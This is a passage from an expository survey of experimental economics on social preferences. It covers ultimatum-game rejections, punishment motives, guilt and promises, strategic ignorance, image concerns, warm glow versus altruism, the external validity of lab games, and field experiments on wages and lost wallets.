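| €4.50 | 93% | 91% |
| €5.50 | 92% | 94% |
| €7 | 68% | 73% |
| €8.50 | 58% | 60% |
| €10 | 55% | 57% |

When a proposer offered €3, 68 per cent of responders refused, and 51 per cent still refused when the computer made the same offer. By this measure, three quarters of the refusals did not depend on the proposer's intentions. In the 2003 experiment with an 8–2 split, the comparable share was about two fifths.

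Bellemare and colleagues estimated that α, which measures how much people dislike being behind, averaged 1.89 when a computer made the offer. It rose by 0.38, or about a fifth, when a person deliberately made a low offer. Intentions mattered more to young, educated people, especially when offers were generous, so experiments with students may exaggerate how much intentions matter to everyone else.

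The exact figures call for some caution because the computer made every offer equally often, so it offered €3 or less much more often than real proposers did. Some responders may have resented the unfair odds as well as the unequal payoffs. Falk and colleagues had used realistic odds to avoid this problem.

Responders also refuse generous offers more often than the Fehr–Schmidt model can explain. Accepting €7 puts a responder €4 ahead and gives her a utility of 7 − 4β, so she should refuse only if her β is above 1.75. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a β of 1 implausible, yet 27 per cent refused €7 from the computer. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that older people may refuse large gifts from strangers out of pride or suspicion, but this explains refusals of a computer's offer less well. Some responders may have misunderstood the game, or followed a rule against taking more than their share.

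The researchers also asked responders what offers they expected. Those who thought a low offer unlikely were more inclined to reject one from a proposer. The published version, *Preferences, intentions, and expectation violations* (2011), therefore treats a disappointed expectation as a possible cause of rejection. According to the estimates, if people expected proposers to be very stingy, they would accept low offers from them even more readily than they did from the computer.

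### What punishers want

Rejecting a low offer hurts the proposer and also makes the payoffs equal, so it could express anger or a dislike of inequality. To separate these motives, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran another ultimatum game in which a rejection took 2 points from each player. Rejecting an 8–2 split left the proposer with 6 points and the responder with none. The gap between them was still 6, so an inequity-averse responder would lose 2 points by rejecting without reducing the inequality.

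When rejecting an 8–2 split took 2 points from each player, leaving the gap between them unchanged, 19 per cent rejected it, compared with 56 per cent when a rejection left both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt infer that about a third of ordinary rejections reflect a pure taste for punishment. The true share could be higher, because giving up 2 points now took only 2 from the proposer instead of 8, and even angry people may punish less when it does less damage.

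The same question arises in public goods games, where a free rider ends up with more money than the contributors. Someone who punishes him might want to hurt him or to close the gap. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tried to separate these motives by reducing the gap before anyone could punish.

In an experiment in Nice, 320 people played a public goods game once in groups of four. In some groups everyone started with 240 tokens, and in others the four players started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. After players contributed, a flat tax in half the groups paid for equal transfers to all members. Players then received 60 more tokens. They could keep these or spend them to take tokens away from other members, three for each one spent. Players hadn't known about this last stage when they chose their contributions, so free riders had not ignored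 a threat of losing tokens.

If punishers mainly want equality, they should punish less after redistribution, but the total amount of punishment didn't change significantly. People who had shown more inequality aversion in an earlier task also didn't punish free riders more, while people who described themselves as more inclined to retaliate did.

Inequality seemed to affect whom people punished. In groups with unequal starting amounts and no redistribution, a free rider with 100 more tokens received about 3.1 more punishment points. After redistribution, the difference fell to 0.7 and was no longer significant. Andersson and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. The planned analyses suggest that retaliation was the main motive, but the task may have measured inequality aversion poorly and the study could have missed a small effect.

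People may also enjoy punishing. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned the brains of investors whose trustees had betrayed them in a trust game. When punishment was free, almost all the investors imposed the maximum. When they had to pay $1 to take $2 from the trustee, most still punished, but less. The dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when they could really take money away than when the punishment was only symbolic. This supports a taste for punishment, but it can't show whether the investors enjoyed revenge or the smaller gap in payoffs, because each $1 they spent both hurt the trustee and narrowed the gap.

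### Promises and other people's expectations

Guilt aversion doesn't give people a reason to punish, so tests of it look at generosity. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's 2000 experiment, the finder of a lost wallet could keep the money or leave it for the owner, who could then pay the finder a reward out of 20 units. Owners who thought the finder expected a larger reward paid more. This fits guilt aversion, but a social norm of rewarding finders could raise both the payments and the expectations.

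In 2006 Charness and Dufwenberg studied promises in a trust game. If Ben doesn't trust Ann, they get $5 each. If he does, she can keep $14 and leave him with nothing, or share, which gives her $10 and him a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average. If Ben gets nothing, he can't tell whether Ann cheated him or he was unlucky. Ann can send Ben a message before he decides whether to trust her.

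When people in Ann's position promised to share, 79 per cent of their partners trusted them and 79 per cent of them shared. Without a promise, 37 per cent of partners trusted them and 33 per cent of them shared. Those who shared thought, on average, that their partner had put the chance of sharing at 67 per cent. Those who kept the money thought their partner had put it at 43 per cent.

The guilt formula shows how such beliefs could matter. Keeping the money earns Ann $4 more than sharing it. If she thinks Ben saw a 67 per cent chance that she would share, she believes he expected $6.70, and she shares if her G is above 0.6. If she thinks he saw a 43 per cent chance, she believes he expected $4.30, and she shares only if her G is above 0.93. A promise can therefore make Ann more likely to share by raising the amount she thinks Ben expects.

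Ann's decision to share could instead cause her belief about Ben's expectations, because once she has decided, she may assume that he expected it. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking recipients what they expect and telling the dictator the answer. Two such studies found that dictators gave more when recipients expected more, and two found no relationship. A weakness of this method is that the dictator may infer from the recipient's answer what people consider normal.

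Christoph Vanberg (2008) proposed that people keep promises because they feel bound by them, whatever the other person expects. In his experiment, some participants changed partners after exchanging messages. Their new partners didn't know about the switch, and many had received a promise from someone else, so they still expected generosity. Participants were more willing to keep a promise they had made themselves than one their new partner had received from someone else. If they had cared only about not disappointing people, it shouldn't have mattered who had made the promise.

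Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremnitzer (2017) changed expectations without relying on anyone's words. In their version of the trust game, after Ben had trusted Ann, a random draw gave her either a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to share, and both players learned which. With the payoffs above, if Ben was certain that Ann would share when able, he would expect about $8.30 in the first case and $1.70 in the second. If she then was able to share, guilt would make her do so at a G above 0.48 in the first case, but only above 2.4 in the second.

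Whether or not they had made a promise, people in Ann's position thought their partners expected more when the odds were better. But only those who had promised shared more often as a result. If a promise simply created a duty, people should have kept it equally often at either set of odds. If people disliked disappointing anyone's expectations, those who had promised nothing should also have shared more often when the odds were better.

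The result is easiest to explain if people feel guilty mainly about disappointing expectations they have encouraged. Fehr and Charness similarly regard guilt and the obligation to keep promises as complementary. On this view, a passenger who has promised her taxi driver nothing needn't feel guilty about not giving him a $50 tip, even if he expects one.

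## Whether generosity serves others or the giver's image and sense of duty

A person who keeps a promise to share may care about her partner, want to think well of herself or feel bound by her word. The motive is similarly unclear for most of the generosity seen in experiments. Researchers have tried to identify it by changing what givers know, who sees them, what else they could do with the money and whether the recipient would get help anyway.

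### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let dictators either take $6 and give a recipient $1, or take $5 and give the recipient $5. Fourteen of 19 (74 per cent) chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew there was an even chance that the recipient's payoffs were swapped, so that taking $6 would give the recipient $5, and they could click a button to find out.

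Clicking to see the recipient's payoff was free, so anyone willing to give up $1 to bring a stranger $4 had good reason to click. Yet only eight of the 16 dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's did so. Six of those eight chose the equal split, while all eight who did not click took the $6, so the share of fair choices fell to 37.5 per cent. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

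These are very small numbers, as Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note in *Identity as Self-Image*. In *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found that 40 per cent avoided the information. Fehr and Charness report that fair choices fell from 57 to 41.4 per cent, less than half the original drop. Avoidance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) compared in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*.

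Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, who worked on the meta-analysis, add in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that people who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. They take this as a sign that ignorance is partly deliberate. But a selfish person has no use for the information, so the people who ask would be more generous on average even if nobody wanted an excuse to be selfish.

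Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain how ignorance could serve as an excuse. In their theory, as in Bénabou and Tirole's, a person later judges herself by what she did. Suppose Ann would lose $1.50 worth of self-respect by taking the $6 when she knows it hurts the other person. If she knows there is a conflict, she gives up $1 to avoid that loss. Now suppose she can avoid learning the payoffs, and would lose only 30 cents' worth of self-respect by taking the $6 without looking. Looking would cost her 50 cents on average, because half the time she would find a conflict and give up the dollar. That is more than 30 cents, so she doesn't press the button to reveal the payoffs.

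Fehr and Charness originally wrote in their survey that, in this theory, Ann's later self thinks no worse of her for choosing ignorance. Fehr (2025) corrected this in a *Corrigendum* published that December: ignorance does count against her, though much less than knowing selfishness. This makes the theory more believable, since Ann doesn't have to overlook her own evasion. It also limits what the theory predicts, because Ann would never look if ignorance didn't lower her self-respect, but under the corrected account she looks whenever that loss would be worth more than 50 cents to her. The correction doesn't affect the evidence on how often people have this motive.

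Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran six studies with 6,421 people to test how much information avoidance comes from concern for image. In the control condition, the dictator's payoff went to a third person. The dictator didn't need ignorance as an excuse, because she could look and then choose whatever seemed fair at no cost to herself. Even so, 41 to 56 per cent didn't look, compared with 62 to 73 per cent when their own money was at stake. By this measure, concern for image explains only 14 to 34 per cent of the avoidance.

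Many of the others were probably not paying attention. In one study both payoffs went to the dictator, so not looking could only lose her money, and 55 per cent didn't look. Some people also seem to dislike having to choose between two strangers, or learning that they can't do what's best for both. When Exley and Kessler removed that conflict, the share of people with nothing at stake who didn't look fell from 54 to 44 per cent.

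Changing the default has a much larger effect. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) found that 45 per cent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Bénabou and Henkel think this fits the self-image theory, because refusing to know is harder to excuse than failing to ask. But Exley and Kessler found that requiring a click either way also reduced avoidance from 45 to 20 per cent among people with no money at stake, a drop that inattention explains better.

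There is still good evidence that some people want the excuse. Grossman and van der Weele found that many people who wouldn't look before deciding were willing to look afterwards, so they were not simply uninterested. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, participants could open an envelope to see whether it held a $10 donation before choosing between its contents and money for themselves. Slightly under half left it closed, and about 30 per cent did so even when leaving it closed cost them ten cents. In *Inconvenient Truths* (2013), van der Weele found that more people stayed ignorant when the fair option cost more, but that the size of the other person's possible gain made little difference.

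If 40 per cent of people avoid the information and image explains 14 to 34 per cent of that, then roughly 6 to 14 per cent of people avoid it to protect their image. That is far too few to conclude that fairness is an illusion. Jeffrey Carpenter and Andrea Robbett (2022) also found that the chance to stay ignorant made no significant difference to people's estimated distributional preferences across 45 dictator games. But people who look and then share aren't necessarily all altruists, because looking and sharing is also the best way to think well of oneself.

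### Being seen

People respond much more strongly to an audience. Mari Rege and Kjetil Telle (2004) had participants in a public goods game put their contribution in an envelope and carry it to a box at the front of the room. In one condition the envelope stayed sealed, while in the other each person opened it, counted the money in front of everyone and wrote the amount on a blackboard. The average contribution was 34 per cent when the envelopes stayed sealed and 68 per cent when people counted the money publicly.

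Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, gave dictators a way to hide their choices. Sometimes chance overrode the dictator and gave the recipient a fixed sum out of the $20. Participants knew that everyone would learn who had been paired with whom and what each received, but not what the dictator had chosen. A dictator who cares only about payoffs should ignore the possibility of an override, because her choice makes no difference if one occurs, and otherwise she faces the same decision as she would without it.

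| Fixed sum | Chose an equal split, no override | Chose an equal split, 50% chance of override | Chose the fixed sum, 50% chance of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 57% | 28% | 72% |
| $1 | 69% | just under 40% | about 45% |

Nearly half of the equal splits disappeared once dictators could blame chance for giving less. Image mattered unusually much in this experiment because dictators faced the threat of public identification, so the same fraction may not apply to anonymous games. *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* notes that dictators often give exactly half but rarely slightly less, which concern for image would also explain. Keeping an extra dollar costs the recipient little, but it shows that the dictator didn't share equally.

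Some dictators will pay to avoid dividing the money. In 2006 Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators leave with $9 instead of dividing $10, in which case the recipient would never hear of the game. Nine of 21 left, but only one of 24 did when the recipient would not hear of the game either way. This suggests that those who left were worried about what the recipient would think or expect, since a private rule against keeping the money would have applied equally in both versions.

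Paying people to help a charity can weaken the effect of having an audience. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier (2009) had people press keys to earn donations for the Red Cross. Participants worked much harder when others would learn how they had done. Paying them as well raised their effort in private but not in public, as one would expect from Bénabou and Tirole's theory.

### When dictators can take

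John List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5. When dictators could only give, about 70 per cent gave something, and many gave $2.50. When they could also take $1, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to neither give nor take. Capraro and colleagues report that only 20 per cent took the dollar. So most of the change came from people who stopped giving but did not take.

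Stable preferences over payoffs, whether altruistic or inequality-averse, don't easily explain such a drop. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal and suggested a sceptical explanation, that people who can only give may infer that the experiment is about giving, while those who can take may infer something else.

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's theory of norms offers another explanation. How appropriate an action seems can depend on the alternatives, and giving nothing seems more appropriate when the dictator could have taken money instead. Suppose people rate giving nothing at −0.6 and giving $2.50 at 0.6 when dictators can only give, but at 0.1 and 0.7 when they can also take. If Ann's γ is 3, the difference in appropriateness is worth 3 × 1.2 = $3.60 to her in the first game and 3 × 0.6 = $1.80 in the second. She therefore gives the $2.50 in the first game and keeps it in the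 second.

This explanation depends on the quality of the ratings, which researchers have to collect separately for each game. The evidence is also mixed. People were more generous in Krupka and Weber's "bully" game than in the standard game, as the ratings predicted, but Capraro and colleagues list four other studies that found no such difference. List's result seems more reliable, but it can't show whether people care about the norm itself or about what the experimenter will think of them.

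### Punishment by onlookers

In the third-party punishment game, which Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, many onlookers paid to reduce a dictator's earnings when the dictator gave too little. Wanting to look generous is a poor explanation for this. Fehr and Fischbacher also had onlookers watch a prisoner's dilemma, in which about 46 per cent punished a player who defected against a cooperator, but only 21 per cent punished one whose partner had also defected.

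The second result suggests that onlookers were enforcing a norm of returning cooperation. Inequality aversion could explain some of the punishment in the dictator version. The onlooker has less than the selfish dictator and more than the recipient, and each token she spends narrows the dictator's lead over her by two and her lead over the recipient by one. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, she gains from spending a token if α + β/2 is above 1. Many people have weights that high, so the dictator version alone can't show that onlookers care about norms.

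Image plays some part, since people may want others to see them as defenders of fairness. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien (2007) found that onlookers spent about three times as much on punishment when the experimenter and other participants would know what they had done as when nobody would, but they still spent something in private. Fehr and Charness similarly argue that rejecting a low offer does little for a person's reputation for kindness, because the act isn't clearly generous.

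### When somebody else has already given

Researchers can test concern for the recipient more directly by measuring how much people cut their own giving when taxes fund a gift to the same recipient. A pure altruist should give a dollar less for each dollar of tax, while a warm-glow giver should cut back by less. In laboratory tests, Andreoni (1993) found that each dollar of tax displaced about 71 cents of giving, and Gary Bolton and Elena Katok (1998) found about 74 cents.

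Those figures suggest a mixture of the two motives. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) pointed out that a single figure can't show how strong each motive is, because displacement should depend on how much the recipient already has. When he has almost nothing, another dollar does him a lot of good and concern for him is the stronger motive, but once he has plenty, people give mostly for the pleasure of giving.

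In one experiment, each participant was matched with a child whose home had been damaged by fire and could donate money for books for that child. A foundation contributed a fixed amount, the participant decided how much to add, and no other donor would provide the books. One comparison used two cases. In the first, the participant had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In the second, the participant had $40 and the foundation gave $10. Moving from the first case to the second is like taxing the participant $6 and spending it on the child.

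| Foundation's gift | Displacement | Cut in the participant's gift | Child's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from $4 to $10 | 97% | $5.82 | $0.18 |
| Rises from $28 to $34 | 82% | $4.92 | $1.08 |

Displacement fell as the foundation gave more, as expected if donors have mixed motives. But it was high in both cases, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and his colleagues concluded that altruism explained most of the giving. This is some of the best evidence that donors care what their gifts achieve, because donors who mainly wanted to feel or look generous would have had little reason to give almost $6 less.

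However, the setting favoured altruism because each donor could make a visible difference to one child. Warm glow may matter more in gifts to large charities. Displacement also depends on people noticing the tax. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston (2005) found almost complete displacement when they told participants that a charity's money had come from the participants' own funds, and almost none when they presented the same amounts as starting balances.

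### Walking away from suffering

Someone can care what a gift achieves and still give for her own sake, if she helps only to end her own distress at another person's suffering. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a series of experiments to test this. In 1981 he and his colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine, who was really an actress on videotape, apparently receive electric shocks. After two of the ten rounds, the students could offer to take her place. If they declined, some could leave at once, while others would have to keep watching. To vary how much the students felt for Elaine, the researchers told some that her values and interests were like theirs and others that they were not.

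| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was like them | 91% | 82% |

If students had helped only to avoid watching the shocks, most of those who could leave should have left. Among these students, most who thought Elaine was unlike them did leave, but nearly all who thought she was like them helped. Each group had only 11 students, but a second experiment that varied empathy in a different way produced a similar pattern.

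An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't end the distress. A student who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her or to feel guilty all evening, so taking the shocks may be easier. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. They found that empathic people helped less when they believed a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing.

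Batson's group tested these replies too. In one experiment, people who felt empathy helped just as readily when they expected something else to cheer them up soon. In another, the researchers gave people an excuse to refuse by telling them that most others had refused, and those who felt empathy still tended to help. The philosophers Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that such experiments can't settle the question, because a defender of egoism can always propose another private reward. That is true, but each new reward has to be more specific than the last. The defender must now claim that the student expects distress that will continue after she leaves, that nothing else will relieve and that no excuse will ease. It is simpler to suppose that she wants Elaine's pain to stop.

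### Measuring duty

A sense of duty could make people act well without any feeling for the person who benefits. Experiments on lying offer one test of this. Uri Gneezy (2005) let a sender tell a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. Many senders told the truth although a lie would have paid them better. People were more willing to take the larger sum in an equivalent dictator game, where they could choose it without lying. Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy (2012) found that about a third of senders wouldn't lie even when the lie would have earned both players more. Concern for payoffs can't explain that, though a wish to think of oneself as honest could.

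Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) used people's choices in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games to estimate κ, the degree of morality in Alger and Weibull's formula, together with the two Fehr–Schmidt weights. A model with both κ and the weights explained behaviour better than a model with only one or the other. People fell into two or three types. One type combined inequality aversion with Kantian concern, which means considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Another combined Kantian concern with spite.

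Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the same data to study who rejects low offers. They identified two types of people who do so. One gives nothing as a dictator and the other gives a substantial share, though both have similar levels of Kantian concern. In their model, which adds κ to the Fehr–Schmidt weights, a responder dividing a sum of 1 rejects offers below

α/(1 − κ + 2α),

as long as she would offer at least that much herself. With an α of 0.5, she rejects anything below a quarter of the money if κ is 0, and anything below a third if κ is ½.

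This effect of κ depends on how the model combines the two motives. A higher κ reduces the weight on the money offered but leaves the weight on being behind unchanged, so resentment more easily outweighs the money. A model that scaled down both weights together would not have this effect. Other studies find that people who score higher on measures of morality reject more offers, but that correlation could have other causes, such as a stronger attachment to norms of fairness.

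### What each motive can and cannot explain

None of these motives fits all the experiments, and most people probably have more than one of them.

| Motive | Can explain | Cannot easily explain |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Giving less when others provide; helping Elaine when leaving is easy | Giving less when taking is possible; punishment |
| Warm glow | Gifts that partly survive a tax | Almost complete displacement |
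| Self-image | Some avoidance of information; honesty in private | Avoidance with no money at stake; rejection of low offers |
| Social image | Larger contributions in public; hiding behind chance | Equal splits by dictators who could have hidden |
| Social norms | The effect of being able to take; punishment by onlookers | Why dictators stop paying to leave when the recipient will never know |
| Kantian duty | Cooperation at a personal cost | Rejection of low offers by people who don't mind being behind |

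## Whether the findings hold outside the laboratory

Levitt and List questioned whether people behave the same way outside experiments. Several researchers have since observed participants outside the laboratory.

### Whether choices in games predict other conduct

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had 363 people in London play dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On another day, as each person left the laboratory with £30 in cash, an assistant asked for one of five favours. Of those asked for each favour, 88 per cent helped carry two boxes downstairs, 70 per cent lent their phone for a call, 58 per cent gave money to a children's charity, 33 per cent to an environmental charity and 50 per cent to the laboratory's own research.

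People behaved fairly consistently from one game to another, but their behaviour in the games barely predicted who would help or give outside the laboratory. Only one of 48 correlations between a game and a favour was significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce two or three. In the published version, which LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* summarises, one of 40 correlations was significant, and none remained so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

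The experiment could have missed a modest relationship. Each favour involved only 44 to 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. However, *Variability in repeated economic games* reports an average correlation of 0.03, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 per cent of the correlations between behaviour in the game and behaviour elsewhere were significant, and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of that size means that the game accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in what people do elsewhere. Even this may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a study when it finds a relationship than when it doesn't.

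One explanation is that the games leave out whatever people respond to in daily life. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this in Spain by starting with a dictator game over about €5 and changing it step by step to resemble an encounter with a charity collector. A few days after playing, participants met a real collector in a university square, and some weeks later they received an email about volunteering. Each version of the game in the table keeps the changes made in the versions above it.

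| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another student as recipient | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity as recipient | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Dictators earn the money first | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| A collector asks for it face to face | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts, but the last version is almost the same event as the one it predicts, so it may show only that people respond to collectors with buckets in much the same way each time. The correlation of just 0.02 between donations in the square and interest in volunteering is more informative. If two kinds of helping are so weakly related, no game could predict both well.

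Another explanation is that one choice in one game is a poor measurement. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), in *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, compare it to grading a student on a single multiple-choice question. The standard formula for the effect of such noise is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the other measure),

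where reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites reliabilities for economic games of about 0.6 over six weeks and 0.36 over four months. Suppose the reliability of a game is 0.36, that of a single good deed is 0.2, and the true correlation between the two underlying traits is 0.5. A researcher would then observe 0.5 × √(0.36 × 0.2), or about 0.13. Averaging seven rounds of the game and 14 good deeds would raise both reliabilities to almost 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.39.

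In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts over 14 days. Behavior in the games predicted any single act badly, but it predicted the total much better as the researchers included more rounds and more days. This suggests that the games measure a general inclination to help.

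Some of the successful predictions come from places where people's livelihoods depend on cooperation. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game used nets and traps that let more young animals escape. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) found that, among 49 groups managing forests in Ethiopia, those with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time on patrol. In Peru, Dean Karlan (2005) found that borrowers who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans. Those who sent more money as investors were less likely to repay, perhaps because sending money reflects willingness to take risks as much as goodwill.

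The weight such successes deserve is hard to judge because nobody has settled in advance what each game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to capture that behaviour, and can explain a success with an analogy they think of afterwards. Of the 52 papers they reviewed in leading economics journals, 34 named at least one setting outside the laboratory to which the games should apply. The settings fell into 22 categories, from family life and charity to tipping and military action.

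### Gifts and pay cuts at work

Predicting what each individual will do is a demanding test, and the theories could fail it and still be right about how people respond on average when an employer treats them well or badly. In field experiments on this question, researchers hire people for a single job, so that they can't gain later from working hard now, and don't tell them that it is an experiment.

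For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired students to enter a library's books into a database for $12 an hour. When the students arrived, some learned that they would get $20 instead. These students entered 27 per cent more books than the others in the first 90 minutes, but after that the difference almost disappeared. Door-to-door fundraisers who received a surprise raise also worked harder only at first. Gneezy and List would have got more done with the same budget by paying everyone the ordinary wage.

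The library experiment had only 19 workers, so its result needed checking. *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) reports an experiment that hired 68 people in Germany for a similar six-hour job. The advertisement said the pay would probably be €15 an hour. On arrival, some people learned they would get €20 and others only €10.

| Hourly wage | Books entered | Entries without mistakes | Wages per book |
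|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 219 | 87.7% | €0.55 |
| €15, as expected | 219 | 84.4% | €0.41 |
| €10 | 173 | 90.4% | €0.35 |

The raise had no effect on output, while the cut lowered it by 21 per cent, and the gap lasted all day. Self-interested workers would have made minimal effort at all three wages. The workers whose pay was cut to €10 also made fewer mistakes, so some of them may have worked more carefully as well as more slowly. The number of correct entries fell by about 16 per cent.

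The result matches the laboratory evidence that people repay unkindness more readily than kindness. It also fits Fehr and Charness's view that workers in laboratory gift exchange often put in extra effort because they dislike being better off than the employer, but a student who earns €20 an hour has no reason to think she is better off than a university. The experiment doesn't show exactly what the students paid €10 resented. Student helpers usually earned about €8, so €10 was not a low wage, and they probably resented getting less than they had been led to expect.

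Truman Bewley, who interviewed American managers in the 1990s, found that they avoided cutting pay even in recessions because they feared it would hurt morale. But in the German library, cutting wages by a third reduced output by only a fifth, so each book cost less to catalogue. The managers' caution makes more sense in a long-term job, where workers can also resign or stay resentful for months.

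A gift can raise workers' output more when it shows some thought. In an experiment that Kube, Maréchal and Puppe published in 2012, a thermos flask worth €7 raised output by about 25 per cent, while €7 in cash had little effect. Most workers who could choose between the two took the cash, so the flask's greater effect was not simply due to workers valuing it more. Cash also raised output when the employer had taken the trouble to fold the banknote into a small paper shirt. This is good evidence for theories in which people respond to intentions, because the cash and the flask cost the employer the same.

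The advantage of gifts in kind has not appeared in every experiment. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) hired 446 people to prepare letters for charities and found that neither extra money nor a thermos significantly changed how fast they worked. But speed is hard to change (even a payment of 20 cents per envelope raised output by only 12 per cent), so a moderate increase in goodwill might not show.

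DellaVigna and colleagues therefore looked at whether workers stay on, which workers can vary more easily. They paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry, then asked them to do up to another hour.

| Offer | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| No pay | 2.5 minutes |
| No pay, after a surprise gift of $15 | 8.1 minutes |
| No pay, after a thermos worth $15 | 6.7 minutes |
| 25 cents a minute | 15.6 minutes |
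| 50 cents a minute | 29.9 minutes |

The gifts made people more willing to help, and the thermos did no better than the money. But the $15 gift brought the employer less than six extra minutes, while paying 25 cents a minute brought 13 extra minutes for about $4.

The same experiments help show what kind of goodwill workers feel. An altruist should work harder when her work is worth more to the employer. When a donor promised to double what each letter earned for the charity, output rose by only 1.6 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Yet people worked 10 per cent faster on letters that a charity would use than on practice letters that nobody would use. They seem to have cared whether their work was useful, but not how much good it did. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that warm glow or a norm of doing one's job explains this better than altruism.

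### What colleagues earn

Workers also compare their pay with each other's. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2014) hired people in pairs to sell promotional cards and paid them the same hourly wage. When the employer cut both wages, performance fell by 15 per cent. When he cut only one, by the same amount, that worker's performance fell by 34 per cent, so more than half of the larger drop came from earning less than a colleague. The workers who kept their full wage didn't work harder to justify it, or less hard in sympathy.

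Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani (2018) studied unequal pay over a month in the Indian state of Odisha. They hired 378 people to make goods such as brooms and rope, and put them in units of three. In some units everyone earned the same daily wage, and in others the wage depended on how productive each person had been at the start. The researchers could compare people who earned the same wage but whose colleagues earned either that wage or more.

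Unequal pay lowered output substantially and reduced attendance by 18 percentage points. Workers who stayed away lost that day's wage, so they gave up money to avoid a job they thought unfair. But unequal pay had no noticeable effect where workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. The simplest form of inequity aversion does not predict this, but it is consistent with laboratory evidence that many people accept inequality when someone has earned it.

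David Card and colleagues (2012) used a newspaper's website that listed the salaries of public employees in California. They told a random selection of University of California staff about the site and surveyed everyone some days later. Among people who earned less than the median for similar colleagues, those who had been told about the site were less satisfied with their pay and more likely to say they would look for another job. Telling people above the median about the site did not make them happier.

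Self-interest can explain part of this last result. An employee who discovers that her colleagues earn more has learned that the university might pay her more, or that another employer would. Self-interest less easily explains why an employee who discovers that she is already near the top would not be pleased.

Most evidence from lasting jobs is harder to interpret because workers and employers deal with each other repeatedly. In New Jersey, Alexandre Mas (2006) found that police made fewer arrests after arbitrators awarded them less than they had asked for. The officers may have been angry, but they may also have wanted a better award next time. Kube and colleagues mention a second selfish reason to work less after a pay cut: workers have less to lose from dismissal when the job pays less. Neither reason applies to a job that lasts one day. Workers in the Indian experiment could have stayed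 away to bargain, but they would have had to coordinate, and Breza and her colleagues found that unequal pay made units worse at working together.

### Lost wallets and large windfalls

People who keep a lost wallet almost never face consequences, so Alain Cohn and three colleagues (2019) used lost wallets to test honesty in 40 countries. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and other public places, saying they had found them on the street and had to hurry off. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

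People were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained money, the opposite of what one would expect if they were selfish. On average, 40 per cent of people reported a wallet without money and 51 per cent reported one with money. In Britain, Poland and the United States, where the researchers also tried a larger sum, the figures were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with $13 and 72 per cent with about $94.

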